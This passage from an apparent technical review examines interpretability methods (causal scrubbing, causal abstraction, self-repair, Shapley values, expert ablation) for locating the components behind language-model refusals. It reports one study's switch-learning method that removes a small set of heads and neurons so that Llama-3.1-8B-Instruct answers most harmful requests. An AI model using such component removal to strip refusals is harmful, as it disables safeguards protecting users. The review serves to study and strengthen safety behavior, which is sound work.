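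In five of six models, replacing the detection heads' output in a harmful run with their neutral output closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in refusal-head activity between harmful and neutral runs. Putting their harmful output into a neutral run closed more of the gap, 39.4% to 70.6%. This resembles the OR arrangement, in which the detection heads can activate the refusal heads, but other components keep the refusal heads active when the detection heads do not. In the sixth model, Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%. These percentages measure refusal-head activity, so they do not show how many responses would change.

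*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a real head that resembles $D$. This head, in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, ranked only 292nd among the model's 1,152 attention heads by direct contribution to refusal tokens. But disabling it reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads under study. Frank calls it a gate and the later heads amplifiers. Similar tests found partial dependence on an earlier head in Phi-4-mini (three of five later heads) and Gemma-2-2B (two of three).

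"Gate" suggests more control than the results support. Swapping the head's activity between prompts closed only about 1% of the gap in how likely the model found an ordinary answer, and 0.3% in the other direction. Frank tested only ten heads this way, so a stronger one could exist among the rest. The Qwen3-8B prompts also concerned topics that are politically censored in China, and the model refused only 9 of 120 outright. In Phi-4-mini, where people judged the responses to harmful requests, the model still refused 32 of 33 after Frank disabled the corresponding head. Disabling ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. The order of events Frank describes is plausible, but no single head in it controls whether these models refuse.

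### Causal scrubbing

Path patching shows whether a path matters but not what information it carries. The path from $D$ to $B$ might carry a judgment that the request is harmful, or only the fact that it mentions a weapon. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes a method for testing explanations that specify both the path and the information it carries.

The researcher first draws the explanation as a diagram of simple steps, such as "is the request harmful?" followed by "refuse", and matches each step to a part of the model. If the explanation is correct, many changes to the model's activity should make no difference:

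- Activity with no role in the explanation can come from any other prompt.
- Activity with a role can come from any prompt on which the corresponding step has the same result.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example of causal scrubbing. If a component only detects whether a number is even, its activity on one even number should be interchangeable with its activity on another.

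The algorithm starts at the output and works back toward the prompt, choosing a random permitted replacement at every step. It makes all the replacements in the same run, so a single output may combine activity from dozens of prompts. If the behavior survives, whatever information the replacements destroyed was not needed for it. The usual score compares the model's loss, a measure of its error, before and after:

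$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the original model's loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the prompts. A score of 100% means that the scrubbed model does as well as the original, and 0% means that its loss is equal to $L_{\text{shuffled}}$.

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and a more detailed one that combined them recovered 72%. A more specific explanation allows more replacements, so it has more ways to fail. For the pattern-continuing heads, the simplest explanation recovered 35%, and one that added several more routes recovered 86%.

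The number of paths limits causal scrubbing as well. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* calls it impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, because each of exponentially many paths requires part of a model run. The paper's automated search considers only whether a connection matters, not what information it carries, so it needs only two prompts at a time, one for the connections that matter and one for the rest.

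### Scrubbing the hypothesis that ten heads carry refusal

None of the refusal studies above uses causal scrubbing, so this example is invented. A model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts on the same topics. It gives a probability of 0.9 to refusing each harmful prompt and to answering each harmless one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct response, here $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.1. Shuffling the correct responses among the prompts makes half of them wrong. The loss on those is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3, so the average loss rises to about 1.2.

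A correlational score has picked out ten heads, and a researcher claims that "these heads carry refusal". This could mean at least three things, each of which permits different replacements:

- *Only these heads matter.* The ten heads keep their activity from the actual prompt, and everything else comes from random prompts.
- *They carry only whether the request is harmful.* The ten heads' activity can now also come from any prompt with the same label.
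- *Two of them detect harm and the other eight write the refusal.* The eight receive the detectors' output from a prompt with the same label, and everything else that reaches them comes from random prompts.

| Hypothesis | Loss after scrubbing | Loss recovered | Recovered relative to a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ten heads matter | 0.21 | 90% | 81% |
| They carry only harmfulness | 0.32 | 80% | 63% |
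| Two detect, eight write | 0.76 | 40% | −11% |

On these numbers, the ten heads account for most of the behavior, and most of what they contribute is information about harm. They also seem to carry something else the model uses, because swapping their activity between prompts with the same label lowers the score by 10 points. The proposed division of labor fails, and the eight heads evidently depend on more than the two detectors.

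A score of 40% is worse than guessing. A model that gave refusal a probability of 0.5 on every prompt would have a loss of 0.69, which counts as 46% recovered. The baseline with shuffled answers is easy to beat because the original model is confident, so its loss is very high when half the answers are wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out this problem and suggest a uniform guess as a better baseline, which the last column uses.

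The prompts also limit what the test can show. If every harmful prompt were about chemistry and every harmless one about travel, the hypotheses "these heads carry harmfulness" and "these heads carry the topic" would permit the same replacements and receive the same score. If both topics included harmful and harmless prompts, the harmfulness hypothesis would permit a swap between prompts about making nerve gas and forging a passport, while the topic hypothesis would permit one between prompts about making nerve gas and making soap. The nerve gas and soap swap should damage the model's behavior if the heads carry harmfulness.

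### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing checks that the behavior stays the same after changes that should not affect it. Causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop in *Causal Abstraction*, also covers changes that should alter the behavior. The explanation is a small causal model, and researchers make matching changes to it and to the neural network. If the explanation has a step "is the request harmful?" that corresponds to the ten heads, then it predicts a refusal when that step is changed from "no" to "yes". Copying the heads' activity from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one should therefore make the network refuse. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the explanation predicts.

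The theory of causal abstraction includes activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing as special cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest test of an explanation and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) objects that researchers using either approach tend to compare final outputs without directly checking that the explanation's intermediate steps match the network's.

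Neither path patching nor causal scrubbing generates the hypothesis it tests. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss a real causal structure.

### How a poor explanation can score well

The hypothesis that every component matters in every way permits no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. Reporting the size of the explanation with the score addresses this problem. In a study of how GPT-2 small completes number ranges, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that two of the 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the behavior, and eight recovered 98.0%. Wang and colleagues test for minimality, which requires every component to make a noticeable difference when it is removed after some set of others. Published explanations may still be larger than necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit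 Hypothesis in LLMs* reports two from which researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect.

An explanation can also leave out components that the model uses. Suppose five identical heads promote refusal, and any three are enough to produce it. An explanation with only three of them reproduces the behavior perfectly, so its score gives no sign that the other two exist. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this limitation and say their score measures sufficiency, not completeness. To test for completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same components from their 26-head explanation and from the full model, then compared the two. The explanation reproduced 87% of the full model's performance, and it usually stayed close to the model after random removals. But a deliberate search found removals that left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is large given that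 the intact model's logit difference is 3.56. Because a high recovery score does not rule out missing components, researchers who want to find everything that supports refusal need this kind of search.

Errors can cancel when a study compares averages. If scrubbing raises the loss by 0.5 on one prompt and lowers it by 0.5 on another, the average does not change. Likewise, a model that refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts may still refuse 80 after scrubbing, but 15 of them may be prompts that it used to answer. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt and averaging the absolute differences avoids this cancellation. It does not help when an explanation omits heads that work against the behavior, because removing them can make up for losses elsewhere on the same prompt. For this problem, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the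 score most. If the adversary can change the score a lot, the explanation has left out something important.

Even when errors can't cancel out, an average can hide rare failures. An explanation may hold for 99 ordinary requests and fail completely for one jailbreak. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained effect instead of the average when rare failures matter, as they usually do in safety work. The largest effect still covers only the tested prompts, and they note that a path with no effect on those prompts may matter on others.

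The ranking of components also depends on the prompts and the measure. Frank used three methods on Qwen3-8B, and each ranked a different head first. With one method, the top three heads stayed the same when the set of prompts changed, but about half of those ranked 7th to 20th changed. Some disagreement between methods is expected because direct contribution and total effect are different quantities, as $D$ and $B$ show. The instability lower in the ranking is more troubling for anyone who plans to protect the top 20 heads.

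It is also unclear what an intermediate score means. One of the developers of causal scrubbing later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and regretted having assumed otherwise. Another view in the same discussion is that causal scrubbing is still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, and that its low scores reflect weak explanations. These views are compatible, because a score of 20% is good evidence that an explanation is missing something, but a score of 80% does not establish that it is good enough for a particular use. The developer suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding prompts on which the model fails.

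Refusals are hard to study at the path level because a refusal is a whole response, while most path-level studies score only the tokens at one position. Choosing that position is harder for models that reason before they answer, since their first tokens are neither a refusal nor an answer. Weng and colleagues patched at the point where the visible answer begins. With reasoning turned off, patching attention in Gemma4-12B raised the number of refusals from 14 to 58 of 100 harmless prompts, and holding the later MLPs at their original values brought it back to 16. With reasoning turned on, the same kind of patch raised it only from 8 to 9. The reasoning may already have determined whether the model would refuse, in which case the patch came too late to change the outcome.

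Weng and colleagues checked 4,200 full responses as well as the token score. In Qwen3.5-9B, patching attention reliably shifted the token score toward refusal on harmless prompts, but the model refused 29 of 100 both before and after the patch.

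## Backup components and Shapley attribution

Intervening on a component gives good evidence that it matters if the model's response changes, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't matter if the response stays the same. In Frank's tests on Phi-4-mini, disabling one attention head barely affected refusals, but disabling ten removed most of them. A researcher who stopped after the first test could have concluded that attention heads have little to do with refusal in this model. One possible reason is self-repair, in which other parts of the model make up for what an ablation removed. Self-repair can cause ablation to give low scores to the components that contribute most to a behavior.

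### Self-repair in layers and heads

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how each layer affected the logit of the model's preferred next token, comparing the layer's direct effect, which bypasses all later layers, with its total effect when they patched in its output from a different prompt.

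For most prompts and layers, removing a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect. The total effect should be at least as large, because removal takes away the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which often push down the logit of the leading token, also pushed it down less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss. The size of the direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance.

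Earlier researchers suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. This model was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and at ordinary text instead of a narrow set of facts. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens and repeated the test on other models. With $\text{DE}$ for the head's direct effect on the correct next token, their measure is

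$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied widely across tokens for the same head. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

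Rushing and Nanda find some reassurance in the fact that the repair is incomplete. Researchers only need to distinguish important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. This is less reassuring for refusals, because most studies count them as yes or no. In the invented model, removing $B$ lowers the refusal score from 1 to $-1$. If other components restored 70% of that loss, the score would fall only to 0.4, so the model would still refuse and the refusal rate would not change.

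### Wiring patterns that hide a component's effect

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple arrangements in which a component has a large direct effect and no total effect. In both, the output is the sum of an early component and a later one. Suppose the early component normally contributes 2:

| Arrangement | Early component | Later component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
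| Erasure, early component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup, early component removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under erasure, the later component cancels whatever the early one writes, so the early one has no net effect. Under backup, the early component produces the entire output unless it is removed, in which case the later one takes over. Ablating only the early component therefore leaves the output unchanged in both cases. Ablating both components distinguishes them, because the output stays at 0 under erasure but falls from 2 to 0 under backup.

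Real networks contain partial versions of both. Rushing and Nanda traced some of the compensation to individual neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's lost contribution in more than 40% of the cases they examined. But which neurons compensated varied with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens, so a fixed list of backups for that head would often be wrong.

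Some self-repair involves no other component at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, and dividing by the smaller factor $S'$ then enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

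Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is then $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation is especially prone to this effect, and they recommend either avoiding it or holding the scale factor at its original value during the test.

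### Components that matter only after another is gone

Backup components are best documented in the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small lowers the model's margin for the right answer by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight known backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

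To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured every other head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads working and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect increased. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by single ablation and 50% by chance. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell from 94% to about 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how damaged the model is.

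They also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. No score built from these three measurements can tell the two apart, including activation contrasts, attribution patching and one-at-a-time ablation. Their own method can, but it needs a list of main components to remove first. If a team studying refusal starts with the wrong list, it will find the backups of the wrong components.

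Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they changed their activity in steps. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ is the normal activity, $\lambda = -1$ is the activity on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. Between these limits, the contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

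$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights because they contribute more to the verdict as the main neurons' signal weakens. On this account, the counterweights always oppose the main neurons, and ablation only releases that opposition.

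This is compatible with the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues described. If $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the component contributes nothing at the normal dose, 1 at the midpoint and 2 at the opposite extreme. It looks dormant in the intact model, although its response follows the same straight line throughout. Ahmad and colleagues also found this straight-line pattern when GPT-2 small completed sentences with names. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed it, and all seven were counterweights. But both tasks are narrow, and in the true-or-false task the researchers tested only components linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the pattern may not describe self-repair in general. They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough figure, which was for a different task and measure.

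Another problem with comparing ablations is that setting neurons to zero can give them different doses. If a neuron has an activity of 3 on a harmful prompt and 1 on the matching harmless one, the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of $-2$, which pushes it well past its harmless value. For a neuron with activities of 1 and $-1$, the midpoint is zero, so setting it to zero is a dose of 0. A ranking by zero ablation therefore compares a strong push on the first neuron with a mild one on the second.

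Self-repair can also grow during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a preliminary test on one head that helps complete sentences with names, in which self-repair of the head increased as fine-tuning on the task continued. If safety training has a similar effect on refusals, the models with the most safety training would be the hardest to study by removing one component at a time.

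### The Shapley value

One-at-a-time ablation removes each component while all the others are present, so a backup can hide its effect. The Shapley value also takes into account the component's effect when other components are missing. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) explains how it applies to neural networks.

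The players are the components, and a coalition $S$ is a set of components that researchers leave working while they ablate the rest. For refusal, the payoff $v(S)$ can be the refusal rate with only $S$ working, minus the rate with every listed component ablated. Imagine starting with all of them ablated and restoring them one by one in some order. Each component gets credit for the change in the refusal rate at the moment of its return. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all $n!$ possible orders:

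$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i^R \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^R\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_i^R$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in order $R$. This is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the payoff of the full set.
- **Null player:** a component that never changes the payoff, whichever others are working, gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two components that make the same difference to every coalition get equal values.
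- **Additivity:** if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each component's value is the sum of its two values.

Twenty components can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, so researchers usually average over a random sample of orders. Each sampled order gives a credit for every component. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

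### Two interchangeable heads, with and without a gate

Suppose either of two heads, $R_1$ and $R_2$, is enough to make a model refuse every harmful prompt. A third head, $T$, resembles component $A$ in the invented model. It is highly active on harmful prompts but has no effect on the response. Removing any one head leaves the refusal rate unchanged, so single ablations give all three heads a score of 0.

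In the next example, a gate, $G$, replaces $T$, and the model refuses only if $G$ and at least one of the other two heads, $R_1$ and $R_2$, are working. Removing $G$ stops all refusals, while removing $R_1$ or $R_2$ alone changes nothing, so single ablations give 1 for $G$ and 0 for the others. The table lists every order in which the heads can be restored and, for each order, the head that brings back refusals.

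| Order with $T$ | Refusals return with | Order with $G$ | Refusals return with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T, R_1, R_2$ | $R_1$ | $G, R_1, R_2$ | $R_1$ |
| $T, R_2, R_1$ | $R_2$ | $G, R_2, R_1$ | $R_2$ |
| $R_1, T, R_2$ | $R_1$ | $R_1, G, R_2$ | $G$ |
| $R_1, R_2, T$ | $R_1$ | $R_1, R_2, G$ | $G$ |
| $R_2, T, R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_2, G, R_1$ | $G$ |
| $R_2, R_1, T$ | $R_2$ | $R_2, R_1, G$ | $G$ |

In the model with $T$, the interchangeable heads $R_1$ and $R_2$ each get the credit in three of six orders. Their Shapley values are therefore 1/2 each, and the value for $T$ is 0, which correctly separates the heads that cause refusals from the one that only tracks harm. In the model with the gate, $G$ gets the credit in four orders and the others in one each, so the values are 2/3 for $G$ and 1/6 for each of the others.

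Single ablation measures the credit a component gets when it is restored last, which happens in $1/n$ of the orders that the Shapley value averages over. When the effects of components add up, a component gets the same credit in every position, so the two methods agree.

Each interchangeable head's share of the credit can be very small. With ten such heads and no gate, each head has a value of 1/10. If there is also a gate, the gate has a value of 10/11 and each head has 1/110. A researcher who keeps only components above some cut-off could discard all ten heads, even though the model cannot refuse without at least one of them.

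### Why attention weights are a different quantity

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that attention weights cannot be Shapley values unless every player receives the same attention, even though both divide a fixed total. In their proof, the players are the model's representations of tokens, and each player's share is the attention it receives. Since Shapley values add up to the payoff, the payoff must be the total attention.

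Any player that attends to others has attention weights that sum to 1. Adding it to a coalition raises the total by 1, so its Shapley value is 1, however much attention it receives. Adding a player that attends to nothing, such as an input embedding, leaves the total unchanged, because the other players redistribute its share of their attention when it is absent. Its Shapley value is 0, even though at least one input embedding receives attention. Both results contradict the assumption that a player's Shapley value equals the attention it receives.

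However, the proof is narrower than the claim. Efficiency fixes the payoff only for the full set of players. One could define a smaller coalition's payoff as the attention its members received in the original run, without recomputing any weights. Each player would then add the attention it received to any coalition it joined, so that amount would be its Shapley value. The proof shows only that attention weights are not Shapley values in the more natural game, where the model redistributes attention when a player is missing. In both games the payoff is attention, so neither gives a reason to treat attention weights as a measure of what causes refusals.

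### Shapley values in language models so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to use Shapley values to attribute refusals to heads, neurons or experts. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) computes Shapley values for jailbreak attacks rather than model components. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) scores attention heads, but for their role in handling grammar, such as choosing between "themselves" and "herself".

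In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, the closest precedent for experts, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated a Shapley value for each of the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B on arithmetic, language identification and naming capital cities. To check the arithmetic ranking, they removed experts and tested the model on school math problems, on which it normally scores about 65%. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed the 40 top-ranked experts, but by only 14% when they removed the 70 lowest-ranked. They attribute the small drop partly to redundancy among experts. These results support using the ranking to identify which experts matter for arithmetic. Nobody knows whether refusals would give an equally clear ranking.

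An attribution method can be named after Shapley without intervening on the model. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores experts for pruning using only records of which ones the router selected together. The payoff of a group of experts is the number of times the router chose exactly that group. An expert scores higher if its usual partners rarely appear in other groups, which suggests that the expert would be hard to replace. The method never removes an expert or examines the model's answer. Zhang says that the result is an approximation, not the exact Shapley value of a full game. If the method were applied to harmful prompts, it would measure association, as routing frequency does.

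### Limits of Shapley attribution

The most obvious limit is computation. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders, or up to 256,000 combinations of working experts, which took almost nine days on one high-end graphics processor. Small values are still uncertain after that many samples. If the payoff arrives all at once, as in the examples with three heads, an expert with an average share of the credit has a value of 1/256, or 0.4%, and the standard error after 1,000 orders is about 0.2%, half of that value. Sampling the same number of orders for the roughly 350,000 MLP neurons of Llama-2-7B would require 350 million combinations.

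Shapley values can be calculated exactly when there are few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) divides a single head's contribution among its query, key and value, the three inputs from which a head computes where to attend and what to copy. These three players form only eight coalitions. A study of refusal could feasibly use ten groups of heads as players, which would form 1,024 coalitions, but it would produce a value for each group and not for the heads inside it.

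Shapley values also depend on what researchers replace an ablated component with. In the invented model with the score $y = 4B + C - 3$, $B$ is 0.5 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and $C$ is always 2. The payoff is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise. If ablation means setting a component to zero, the model needs both components to refuse a harmful prompt, so each gets 1/2. If ablation means using the component's activity on a harmless prompt, ablating $C$ changes nothing, so $B$ gets 1 and $C$ gets 0. The four conditions hold in both cases. They guarantee a fair division of whatever payoff the researchers defined, but not that the ablation was sensible.

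Many of the coalitions are also unlike anything that occurs in normal use. A component in the middle of a random order is restored while half of the others are still missing. With that much damage, a model may produce gibberish, which contains no refusals. A component that the model needs for writing coherent sentences would then get credit for refusal, because the model cannot refuse until that component is restored. Dixit and colleagues found an expert of this general kind near the start of Mixtral, with a very high value in all three of their domains. Computing values for an unrelated ability too would help identify such components. Restricting the calculation to combinations that the router selects, as Zhang does, avoids the strangest coalitions, but the result is no longer the Shapley value of the original game.

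A single number per component also cannot show how components work together. Suppose a model has just two refusal heads. The Shapley values are the same whether either head is enough or both are necessary:

| Arrangement | Value of each head | Refusal rate after losing one | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1/2 | 100% | −1 |
| Both heads are necessary | 1/2 | 0% | +1 |

The last column is $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$, the pair's payoff minus the sum of what each head achieves alone. It is negative for substitutes and positive for heads that work only together. This difference matters more than the equal values to a team that wants to protect refusals, because damage to one head is harmless if the other can replace it but disastrous if the two work only together. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values cannot reveal such dependence and suggest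 analyzing pairs. However, their 256 experts form 32,640 pairs, and analyzing pairs may miss larger groups of substitutes.

### Learning a whole set at once

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for a set of components instead of scoring each one individually. It attaches a switch to every attention head and MLP neuron and learns which ones to turn off. A switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so the method uses the on-or-off value when it runs the model and treats the switch as continuous when it computes the gradient. Training uses 100 examples and takes about half an hour.

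Yu and colleagues learn two sets of switches. The first identifies a small set of components whose removal stops refusals while leaving other abilities intact. The second identifies a small set that still blocks harmful answers when everything else is off. The example with three heads shows why these can differ. With two interchangeable heads and no gate, stopping refusals requires removing both $R_1$ and $R_2$, but either one is sufficient on its own. With the gate, removing $G$ is enough, and the smallest sufficient set is $G$ plus one other head. Searching for sets therefore finds the interchangeable heads that single ablation misses, but in a model with a gate, the smallest set to remove would not include $R_1$ or $R_2$.

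In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers, from 0.8% to 96.9%. On a separate set of harmful tasks, the rate rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The score on a broad test of knowledge dropped from 69.7% to 64.2%, so the removed components did not affect only safety, but the model clearly still worked. This is strong evidence that refusals in this model depend on at least some of those components.

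The evidence for the sufficient set is weaker. With only 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons left on, attack success was 0%, which Yu and colleagues interpret as complete safety behavior. But a model that produces gibberish would also have an attack success rate of 0%. They recognize this problem in another experiment, where they attribute a low rate to the model's collapse. To show that the small set is enough for refusal, they would need to count refusals and check that the reduced model does not also refuse harmless requests.

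The set to remove is not unique either. When Yu and colleagues restricted the method to neurons, removing 0.32% of them raised attack success to 96.1%, almost the same as removing heads and neurons together. When they restricted it to heads, removing 8.89% of them raised attack success to 60.2%. The sets seem to be different ways of breaking the same behavior, so a component's membership in one of them does not show that refusal is determined there.

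## Tests on experts in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are well suited to comparing correlational scores with interventions because researchers can easily record the router's choices, and can remove a whole expert and measure what changes. The most thorough comparison so far uses ordinary text instead of harmful requests, so it provides only indirect evidence about refusal. The experiments on refusal are smaller, and most lack a control with randomly chosen experts.

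### Four routing statistics compared with ablation

Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics that pruning methods use to decide which experts to remove: how often the router selects an expert, its average activation norm, the standard deviation of its activation, and its mean routing weight when active. If a statistic measures importance, removing a high-ranked expert should worsen the model's predictions more than removing a low-ranked one.

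The three models were OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which select 8 of 64, 4 of 60 and 6 of 64 experts per layer. The researchers tested five layers in each model, from early to late, which gave 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic. For each combination they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text and followed the same steps at every position:

1. Find the experts that the router selected for this token and rank them by the statistic.
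2. Set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero and record the rise in the loss for the next token, $\Delta L_{\text{high}}$.
3. Restore that expert, do the same to the lowest-ranked one, and record $\Delta L_{\text{low}}$.

If a statistic is valid, the difference $D = \Delta L_{\text{high}} - \Delta L_{\text{low}}$ should be reliably positive. Because the two measurements are paired, Cohen's $d$ is the average of $D$ divided by its standard deviation. The researchers ran 20 tests per model, so they required a p-value below $0.05/20 = 0.0025$ from a t-test. They also required a consistent result from a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences and is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

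None of the 60 combinations passed. Grouping the results by statistic gives this picture:

| Statistic | Positive $d$, out of 15 | Average $d$ | Largest $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency | 10 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Activation norm | 14 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Mean routing weight | 8 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 12 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Engmann and colleagues attribute the mixture of positive and negative values to chance. That explanation fits the results for mean routing weight, but activation norm had a positive $d$ in 14 of 15 cases. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in a thousand times. Activation norm is therefore probably related to importance, but too weakly to be useful. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.06 would mean that the higher-ranked expert is more important in about 53% of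 pairs.

To check that their method could detect an effect, the researchers also ranked experts by their routing weight for the particular token instead of their average weight over the whole text. In OLMoE's final layer, this gave a $d$ of 0.231 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37), with a t-test p-value of 0.0013. With only five tests per model, the threshold was 0.01, so this result passed, but none of the other 14 combinations of model and layer did. A pruning method could not use this score, because it has to choose experts before the model processes the token.

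This check is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers gave opposite labels to two results of almost the same size. The largest of the 60 main results was 0.222, for the standard deviation of activation in Qwen's last layer. Its t-test p-value was 0.002, but the researchers dismissed it as noise because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. They did not dismiss the control result, although its Wilcoxon p-value of 0.019 also missed the threshold of 0.01.

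The experiment was also too small to find modest effects reliably. With 200 positions, the corrected t-test would detect a true $d$ of 0.2 only about 40% of the time. None of the 60 confidence intervals extends above 0.36, so the data rule out a strong relationship in these layers, but the statistics may still contain some information.

### What redundancy hides

Many of the experts the router selects seem dispensable. Engmann and colleagues removed OLMoE's active experts from one layer at a time, starting with the expert with the highest routing weight, and measured the average rise in loss over 500 token positions.

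| Layer | One expert removed | Two removed | Seven of eight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Tenth | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| Sixteenth (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by 0.92, and a rise of 0.431 multiplies it by 0.65. In the early and middle layers, the model can therefore lose seven of its eight active experts with little harm. A pruning method that removes experts from one of these layers will appear to work whatever statistic it uses, so its success is not evidence that the statistic identifies unimportant experts. But the experiment altered only one layer at a time, and a model that lost seven of its eight active experts in every layer might fail completely.

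Even in the last layer, the average rise in loss comes from a minority of tokens. The median rise after removing seven experts was below 0.02, but in the worst 5% of positions it was at least 2.6, which divides the correct token's probability by about 14 or more. Whether a model refuses can depend heavily on the first few tokens of its response, so an expert could be essential at those positions and still look unimportant on average.

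The same study provides evidence that scores that predict a layer's output, such as the weighted activation norms Liu and colleagues tested, may not predict the model's answer. In Qwen1.5-MoE, removing experts with higher routing weights changed the residual stream more, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74. But the size of that change correlated only weakly with the experts' importance for the final prediction, at 0.08 in the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the later ones.

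### From ordinary text to refusal

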